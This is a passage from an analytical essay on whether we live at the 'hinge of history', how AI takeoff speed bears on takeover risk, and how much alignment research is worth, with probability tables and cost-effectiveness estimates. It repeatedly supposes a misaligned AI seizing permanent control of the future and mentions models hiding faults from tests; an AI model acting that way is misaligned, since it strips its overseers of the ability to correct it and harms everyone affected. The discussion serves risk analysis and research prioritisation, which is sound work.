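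Ord used the mathematician Laplace's rule. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every century, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. If the event hasn't happened in $n$ centuries, the probability that it happens in the next one is $1/(n+2)$. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to about 5%, or 2.5% if we assume at the outset that very high and very low chances are more likely than middling ones.

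The choice of prior almost entirely determines the result. The last column uses MacAskill's factor of 100 throughout:

| Starting point | Prior | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, counting people | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| MacAskill, counting centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Ord, counting people | 1 in 20 | 84% |

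The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Ord's priors are that a decisive event will happen this century, while MacAskill's are that this century is the most influential or that we are among the most influential people. Evidence for one claim might also be weaker evidence for the other. But nobody could get from the second row to the fourth by learning more about AI, so most of the disagreement is about how to choose a prior.

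MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person to live would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. If exactly three people ever live, one of them must be the most influential, but the chances the rule gives them add up to only three quarters. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from living later.

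Ord's version has a more serious problem, which he admitted. It implies only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through the past 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. MacAskill argued that, since none has happened, we should think such events are very rare. Ord's 5% is therefore not much more secure than MacAskill's 1 in 100,000. Ord's weaker claim, that the prior should fall over time, is much harder to reject, and MacAskill said he had some sympathy with it.

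Carl Shulman, whose more general view of value lock-in MacAskill had cited, gave two reasons in the same discussion for expecting influence to fall. As the population grows, each person has a smaller share of the influence. And the longer history continues, the more likely it is that somebody has already settled its course. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance that the future would still be open after 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. MacAskill agreed that he should have included these points, but answered that opportunities are no use to people who don't understand them. If we can't influence the distant future any better than chance, a later and larger population might still be the first to have real influence.

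MacAskill assumes that we live near the start of a vast history, which is already a very unusual position. One commenter argued that if we find this suspicious, we should consider that the future may be short, or that we may live in a simulation. If decisive events tend to come early, most of the improbability of our position comes from being early, and living at a decisive moment adds much less. Anyone who rejects the hinge hypothesis because it puts us in an extraordinary position has a similar reason to doubt that a vast future lies ahead.

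### What if the future is short?

MacAskill's first calculation also contains a mistake, which a commenter named William Kiely found. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries follow. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, and dividing 1 by that number gives a prior of roughly 1 in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one remaining, so the prior must be at least 10%.

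The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, puts the correction in general terms. If $N$ is the unknown number of centuries or people, the prior should be the expected value of $1/N$, not 1 divided by the expected value of $N$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] \neq \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

If a trillion trillion people are still to come, MacAskill's method gives a 1 in a million trillion chance that we are among the million most influential people ever. A 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last raises this to at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times higher.

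MacAskill accepted the correction but changed the claim he was testing. He now asks whether we are among the most influential people *and* a vast future lies ahead, because he thinks only a vast future gives our actions such importance. Kiely replied that whether the future is vast might depend on what we do. People who failed to prevent a catastrophe would have had great influence, even though the future was short.

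Mogensen objects to the new claim for a similar reason. Parfit, who coined the phrase "hinge of history", meant a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's definition, if we knew we lived at the hinge, we would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because the definition guarantees that humanity survives. It would be strange to dismiss a warning of disaster because our time would not count as the hinge if the disaster happened.

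MacAskill's argument still applies to people who fear a disaster but expect to avoid it. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks that success would secure the future for good, must believe that a vast future probably lies ahead and that we live at its decisive moment. The correction for short futures doesn't help justify that belief, so they have to defend a prior that favours early times or find very strong evidence.

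### Does the argument refute the model?

MacAskill concludes that anyone who can't accept that we are among the most influential people ever must reject the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story. They can't keep the story and say that our time is merely very important, because in that story superintelligence determines everything that follows.

However, the improbable part of the story is that an AI will soon gain permanent control. The speed and discontinuity of AI development don't affect this. Ours needn't be the most influential time in history if an AI took over in a week but lost control a century later, but it might be if a misaligned AI took forty years to gain permanent control. The argument therefore gives no particular reason to prefer Christiano's gradual takeoff to Yudkowsky's sudden one. If it works, it counts against permanent loss of control in both.

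Weakening the claim of permanence could preserve most of the model. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* suggests supposing that the winner's control would last a long time by human standards but eventually end. That would make the model less improbable in advance, though not quite the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed.

Past trends can also support the other side. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that economic output has grown ten-million-fold or more over human history, and that its growth rate has risen at least a thousandfold. If the growth rate rose another tenfold, the next century could see more growth than all of human history so far. Someone who predicts that little will happen in the next century because a century is short is ignoring this acceleration.

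MacAskill later moved towards this way of thinking. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that since writing his argument he had informally compared two ways of making predictions. The first is to assume that our time is ordinary and that broad trends will continue, and the second is to try to understand what is driving the change. He thought the second had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much stronger, because models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to improve themselves.

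MacAskill gave a more specific reason why "the next five or 10 years really are a special time". Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, though he acknowledged that leading forecasters didn't share many of his views. The interview's editors headed this part "wrong(ish)", which seems fair. Good predictions about solar panels and AI benchmarks are evidence that transformative AI may arrive soon, but they provide little evidence about whether its effects will last for a billion years, and his old argument was mostly about that permanence.

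### What the strong case needs

Suppose people have a 5% chance of permanently losing control of the future in each of the next ten centuries. Their chance of keeping control through all ten is about 59.9%. If research reduces the first century's risk to 4%, that chance rises to 60.5%. The research is useful even though the first century isn't special, because a disaster in any of the ten would be permanent.

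The strong case therefore doesn't require our time to be the most influential in history. It does require a real chance that misaligned AI will permanently end human control, at a time when present research can affect the outcome. If that chance were 1 in 100 million, alignment research would be very hard to defend as one of the most important kinds of work.

MacAskill made a similar distinction in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He thought that even a 0.1% chance that ours is the most influential time might be enough to make preventing extinction or lock-in more valuable than work with only short-term benefits. A time could also be influential enough to justify such work without being the most influential. He found it plausible that people should put significant resources into whatever would be best if ours were the most influential time, whether they thought the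 probability of that was 30% or 0.1%. So MacAskill didn't treat his argument against the model as a reason to abandon work on AI risk.

He did think it might be a reason to save. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and the people who spend it will probably know more than we do. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, and would have had little idea how to help the distant future. If our descendants will see us as similarly ignorant, perhaps we should leave the money to them. Saving would then compete with alignment research for money even if the danger from AI is real.

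The relevant comparison is with times to which we can pass resources. Mogensen points out that past people's influence matters to the decision whether to spend now or save only as evidence about the future. Opportunities a million years from now don't matter if no fund can last that long. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* gives the example of a single 20-year period in the next thousand years when spending would be better than saving. The prior probability that we live in that period is 1 in 50, which ordinary evidence could easily overcome. MacAskill accepts that this comparison is the one that matters for action, but he still thinks it unlikely that people alive now will be more influential than everyone else in the next thousand years.

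Alignment research also has a deadline. If, in twenty years, developers build a system capable of taking permanent control, money saved now at 5% a year will have grown only about 2.7-fold, and research done afterwards will be too late. Saving makes more sense if the danger is centuries away, or if researchers know too little about future AI to do useful work now. MacAskill made the second point when he wrote that researchers had only recently learned, from the success of deep learning, what kind of technical work might help.

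Shulman thought that people could have developed much of the theory of alignment long before anyone did, since Alan Turing and I. J. Good had discussed the possibility of very powerful machines when computing was new. He added that founding a field such as AI safety does much more good per person than enlarging it by 1% later. This favours early research, but it also means each additional researcher matters less as the field grows. MacAskill conceded in reply that he had underestimated how early people could have worked on the problem. In 2025 he recalled finding the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "pie-in-the-sky", and said that the book's influence had proved him wrong.

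Alignment research may not be an alternative to leaving things to future people. MacAskill counts efforts to increase the number of altruists as investment, and Mogensen complains that he gives no general rule for what else counts. Training researchers and developing methods for others to use could count too. One commenter called reducing the risk of extinction "the mother of all punting strategies", because it leaves every other decision to the people who come later. Keeping AI under human control does much the same. If our descendants will be wiser than we are, we have reason to make sure they can still decide what happens.

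MacAskill's remaining argument is that people who seem to live at the hinge are more likely to be in a simulation, since later civilisations would want to study such a time. AI safety work would then matter much less, because a simulated world probably has a short future whatever its inhabitants do. Shulman replied with an example in which people at the real hinge affect $10^{60}$ future lives and later civilisations simulate them $10^{50}$ times. Each simulated person can affect only their own simulated life, so nearly all the value still depends on what the original people do. Even someone who thinks they are probably simulated would therefore have reason to act as if they were not.

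## How much is alignment research worth if the model is unlikely?

You can doubt the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model without ruling it out. Suppose you give it a 10% chance, and think that if it is true, misaligned AI has a 50% chance of permanently ending human control. The total risk then depends on how dangerous you think AI would be if the model were false. In this invented calculation, one person puts that risk at 10% and another at 0.1%:

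| Risk if the model is false | Total risk | Risk after ruling the model out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out the model lowers the first person's estimate of the risk by less than a third and the second person's by about 98%, so only the second person's concern about AI depends on the model. Which of them is closer to the truth depends mostly on how realistic the gradual routes to losing control are.

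The value of additional research depends on how much it would lower the risk, as well as on how high the risk is. If nothing researchers did could change the outcome, the first person would have no more reason to fund them than the second.

The same research programme can achieve more when the danger is greater. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that moves some of its computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month takeoff. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 75%, the extra research cuts it by 24 percentage points, to 51%. If the risk would otherwise be 25%, the research cuts it by 11 points, to 14%. These figures follow from assumptions about risk and aren't estimates of it, but they show why someone might care about a dangerous scenario even if it is fairly unlikely.

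### What does one more researcher add?

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, measures a researcher's effect in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, averting one microdoom saves an average of 8,000 lives. The post estimates that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives through them would cost about $40 million.

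Its simplest model assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, with everyone contributing equally. Each new person then averts about 10 microdooms. A second model, with diminishing returns, gives 49. A third assumes that a tenth of the researchers have nine tenths of the impact, so the average is 286 microdooms even though a typical researcher averts between 10 and 270. The post describes its models as extremely naive, and they all assume a total risk above 20%.

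Dividing the field's achievements by its number of researchers can also overstate what one more researcher would add. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people would have. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage.

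*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses this rule and assumes that each doubling cuts the risk by 5%. Nobody has measured that 5%, and the author, a student, has since admitted that some of the post's other figures were wrong. The rule is still useful for seeing how the value of alignment research depends on how large you think the risk is. If a thousand people work on alignment, one more adds about 1/700 of a doubling and, on that assumption, removes about 1/14,000 of the risk.

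| View | Total risk | Microdooms averted by one more researcher | Present lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the model, 10% risk otherwise | 14% | 10 | 81,000 |
| The model ruled out, 10% risk otherwise | 10% | 7 | 58,000 |
| 10% chance of the model, 0.1% risk otherwise | 5.1% | 3.7 | 29,000 |
| The model ruled out, 0.1% risk otherwise | 0.1% | 0.07 | 580 |

Even the last row describes an extraordinarily useful career, which is a reason to be suspicious of the 5%. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* offers two guesses about what the whole field might achieve. The low one is a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, and the middle one is a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. The expected reduction in risk is 250 times as large under the middle guess as under the low one. That gap is larger than the one between the top and bottom rows of the table,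 so two people who agree about takeoff could still disagree greatly about the value of research.

A new researcher also adds nothing if someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. The student's calculation allows for this by counting only 30% of the researcher's work as additional, but that figure is another guess.

Alignment research could even do harm. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believes much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If each doubling of effort had a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 5% and a 10% chance of raising it by 5%, the average cut would be 4%. If help and harm were equally likely, the average would be zero. The possibility of harm matters most for work that also makes AI more capable or profitable, and it is a reason to choose projects carefully.

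### Would industry do the work anyway?

The table assumes that research cuts the risk by the same percentage whether or not the model is true. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a reason to doubt this in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people worried about existential risk have to do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is gradual, many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products. Companies work on those problems for their own reasons, so an extra researcher may make less difference.

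Some ideas that once seemed to need dedicated researchers may be obvious to any company with a product to fix. For example, developers who want to check a system's answers to hard questions will naturally use other AI systems to do it. Shlegeris had come to see such proposals partly as forecasts of what companies would do anyway.

Gan's model has a similar feature. If safety knowledge grows a good deal without dedicated computing power, then adding such power achieves relatively little.

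Suppose again that the model has a 10% chance of being true, and that the risk is 50% if it is true and 10% if it is false. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much doubling dedicated alignment research would reduce the risk. The 5% and 0.5% cuts are again invented.

| Assumption | Reduction from cases where the model is true | Reduction from cases where it is false | Total | Share from cases where the model is true |
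|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling cuts the risk by 5% in both | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 36% |
| Industry does most of the work if takeoff is gradual, so doubling cuts the risk by only 0.5% there | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.295 | 85% |
| Research rarely helps in an abrupt takeoff, so doubling cuts the risk by only 0.5% there | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 5% |

In all three rows, most of the risk comes from cases where the model is false. But if industry does most of the alignment work in those cases, 85% of the value of extra research comes from the 10% chance that the model is true. Someone could therefore be right that AI is dangerous without a fast takeoff, even if their case for alignment research depends mainly on the possibility of a fast takeoff.

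Readers who disagreed with Shlegeris argued that commercial work would leave out the most dangerous problems. A company whose news feed is full of clickbait will change it once customers complain. It has less reason to change a feed that only shows people opinions they already hold, because they may enjoy it. Developers who keep training a system until nobody complains may likewise remove only the visible faults. Their repairs may also be too specific to help with later systems. A carmaker might fix a thousand separate mistakes in its self-driving software, such as failing to notice certain street signs, without learning anything that would help align a superintelligence.

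A second reply is that some research takes many years however many people work on it. Geologists took decades to accept that continents move. If alignment researchers find a good method, they still have to test it, explain it, teach it and persuade every leading developer to use it. Companies may employ ten times as many people on alignment during takeoff as work on it now, but the extra people can't make up for the lost years. Early work is also more valuable in Gan's model, because knowledge that researchers gain at the beginning reduces the danger at every later stage.

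These replies limit Shlegeris's argument without refuting it. In 2026 companies worked hard on faults that had harmed outsiders, but similar faults came back. Shlegeris advised people to predict which parts of the alignment problem industry will neglect and to work on those. He didn't conclude that they should stop doing alignment research. In a gradual takeoff, estimating a project's value therefore depends partly on forecasting what companies will notice and when.

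### Which research does each picture favour?

If takeoff is abrupt, the first dangerous system may be unlike anything researchers have tested. The main worry in *takes on takeoff*, a post on possible discontinuities in AI progress, is that alignment methods developed before a jump may stop working after it. Researchers who expect a jump have more reason to look for a general theory of goals and decisions that would apply to powerful AI of any design. But they can't test the theory on the system they most need it for until that system exists.

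*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for OpenAI's stated strategy, though its authors don't fully accept that case. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study and experiment on very powerful systems before anyone built the most dangerous ones, so they might do most of the useful safety work during takeoff. They could also use each generation of AI to help align the next, as long as the gap between generations stayed small.

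One reader of the post thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand, because some early assumptions about alignment had turned out to be wrong. If that is right, the case for more research now is weaker, and researchers who expect a gradual takeoff might do best to prepare for it by training people, designing tests and working on problems that take a long time to solve.

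The date of takeoff matters as well as its speed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI arrives soon. Someone who expects today's methods to cause an abrupt takeoff in three years therefore has a stronger reason to study today's models than someone who expects a gradual takeoff in sixty years from technology that nobody has invented yet.

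| Research | Value if takeoff is abrupt | Value if takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| General theory of how a powerful AI forms and keeps its goals | High if the theory is right, since it would apply to new kinds of system | Lower, but it might reveal faults that tests miss |
| Finding and repairing faults in current models | Low if the next system works differently | High, because developers can apply what they learn to the next model |
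| Using AIs to supervise slightly more capable AIs | Low, because the gap in ability is too large | High, if the supervisors are themselves trustworthy |
| Detecting faults that a model hides | High if the method survives the jump | High, because companies are likely to miss these faults |
| Making safe systems cheaper to build | Helps a cautious leader stay ahead | Makes safety easier for many competing companies to afford |

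The last two kinds of work look useful in both scenarios. If one laboratory is far ahead, its lead might last only a few months, so it could use a safety method that added a week to development but perhaps not one that added a year. If many companies are competing, most might accept an extra cost of 1%, but few would accept a hundredfold increase in computing power. Reducing the time or money a safety method requires would therefore help in either case.

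Methods for detecting hidden faults could also work across some kinds of discontinuity. *takes on takeoff* distinguishes jumps caused by a new kind of thinking inside a model from jumps that happen when more of the same thinking crosses a threshold. In the second case, the model's behaviour might change a lot while its internal structure stayed similar, so a method that examined this structure could still work even if every earlier behavioural test had become useless.

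Knowing early which designs people can't make safe would help in both cases. Developers can abandon a design fairly easily while it is still only an idea. Once companies have built profitable products around it, or published a powerful version that anyone can copy, stopping its use may be almost impossible.

### Supporters who think catastrophe is unlikely

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He doubts that AI could go from harmless to world-destroying without dangerous failures along the way, and he thinks people would have years in which AI could help them with alignment. He still calls alignment research "hugely important" and urges readers to consider working on it.

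His estimate multiplies the chances that five things will fail to prevent a catastrophe:

1. People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes the agents safe enough (70%).
3. If it doesn't, better alignment methods do (70%).
4. If those fail too, people see a near miss and shut the systems down (60%).
5. If they don't, the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

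$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

Alignment research most directly affects the third step. If more research raised the chance of success at that step from 70% to 73%, the total risk would fall by a tenth, from about 2.6% to 2.3%. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save about 20 million lives on average. The calculation does not depend on a fast takeoff.

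Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, thinks the estimate is far too low. He says that people who split a forecast into stages often don't update enough between them. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so the chance that other methods will work should fall. Lowering the third probability from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 40% would triple the risk to 7.8%. Harms also points out that people might lose control in ways not on the list, such as gradual disempowerment.

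He shows that splitting a forecast into stages can also overstate the danger. If you require humanity to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and give it a 99% chance each year because that sounds modest, you get a 63% chance of catastrophe. He objects to the method whether it overstates or understates the danger.

Harms and Bentham's Bulldog agree that the danger justifies much more alignment research. Harms also wants to stop the development of superintelligence until alignment researchers understand the problem better, while Bentham's Bulldog favours many partial remedies.

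Garfinkel, too, gives catastrophe a low probability but still considers AI safety a high priority. These examples show that people can support alignment research without accepting the model or expecting a catastrophe, but not that they are right about how much the research can achieve.

### Should small probabilities of vast stakes decide what people do?

A sceptic may find no error in this arithmetic and still distrust it. Imagine that a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives. You think he is almost certainly lying, but multiplying the number of lives by any ordinary small probability that he isn't implies that you should hand over the wallet. Yudkowsky named this puzzle "Pascal's mugging". Most people conclude that something is wrong with the multiplication, even if they can't say exactly what.

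Some arguments for reducing extinction risk do depend on enormous numbers. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in a passage quoted by the newsletter *Future Matters*, argue that we should give some value to the lives of possible future people even if we doubt that those lives count. So many people could exist in the future, they argue, that reducing extinction risk would often still be very cost-effective, provided we have some understanding of what would reduce it. An alignment researcher, unlike the stranger in the street, should be able to offer some of that understanding.

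The chance that one researcher makes the difference is tiny even if the total risk is high. In the first row of the table of researchers, it was about 10 in a million. But doubling the whole field would lower the total risk from 14% to 13.3%, a reduction of 0.7 percentage points, or 1 in 143. A city's fire inspector will probably never prevent a fire that would have killed hundreds of people, but the city still has a good reason to employ inspectors because of what they achieve together. Anyone deciding how much alignment research to fund can likewise consider what the whole field achieves.

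The stakes don't have to include future generations either. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what people should pay if they care only about their own lives. He compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If $s$ is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, his rough calculation is

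$$\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 180 = 0.018$$

The first number means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01%. The second is a 1% risk of extinction. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, about $10 million, divided by a year's consumption of $56,000. The result is nearly 2% of national income, without giving any weight to people not yet born.

Jones then builds a fuller model in which the risk is 1% and spending could remove half of it. In that model, people should spend 15.8% of national income each year for a decade. They should spend nothing if the risk is only 0.1%, or if the money is a fifth as effective as he assumes. When he varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, it was best to spend at least 1% of income in about 65% of them and nothing in 33%.

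These results put a number on the difference between the two people at the start of the section. Ruling out the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model would leave the first with a 10% risk, which is still far above the level at which Jones recommends heavy spending. It would take the second from 5.1% to 0.1%, and from heavy spending to none. (Jones's figures cover every way of reducing the risk, not just alignment research, and they assume that the catastrophe kills people. Those who lost control of the future but survived would lose less by his measure.)

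A result of zero for the second person seems to contradict the earlier estimate that one more researcher would save 580 lives even at a 0.1% risk, because the two calculations use very different assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. The earlier one assumes that doubling a field of a thousand people cuts the risk by 5%. In Jones's main model, the same cut requires about 15% of a year's national income, which is more than $4 trillion for the United States. If the first few thousand researchers are much more productive than later spending, some research could be worthwhile even at a 0.1% risk.

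Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call current underinvestment in AI safety and alignment "colossal", and cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. If the field is small for the size of the problem, there may be easy discoveries left to make. But the field may also be small because researchers don't know what to do, in which case more money would achieve little.

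The objection to relying on small probabilities is strongest when both the risk and the effect of research are tiny. Suppose $10^{36}$ people could eventually live in our galaxy. A project with a one in $10^{20}$ chance of saving them would then save $10^{16}$ lives on average, about a million times the present population. But someone could claim a chance that small for almost any project, including one just as likely to do harm. Such a calculation shouldn't persuade anyone to accept the strong case if they reject the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model, think the other routes to catastrophe are nearly impossible and expect research to make no difference.

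A good reason to do some alignment research may not make it one of the most important things to do. The student's calculation compares a career in AI safety with donations to health charities, and a commenter suggested comparing it with other work that protects the long-run future. Suppose someone puts the risk from misaligned AI at 0.1% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1%. If equal amounts of money would cut each risk by the same percentage, work on pandemics should come first. If they put the risk from AI at 10% instead, alignment research should come first, whether or not they expect a fast takeoff.
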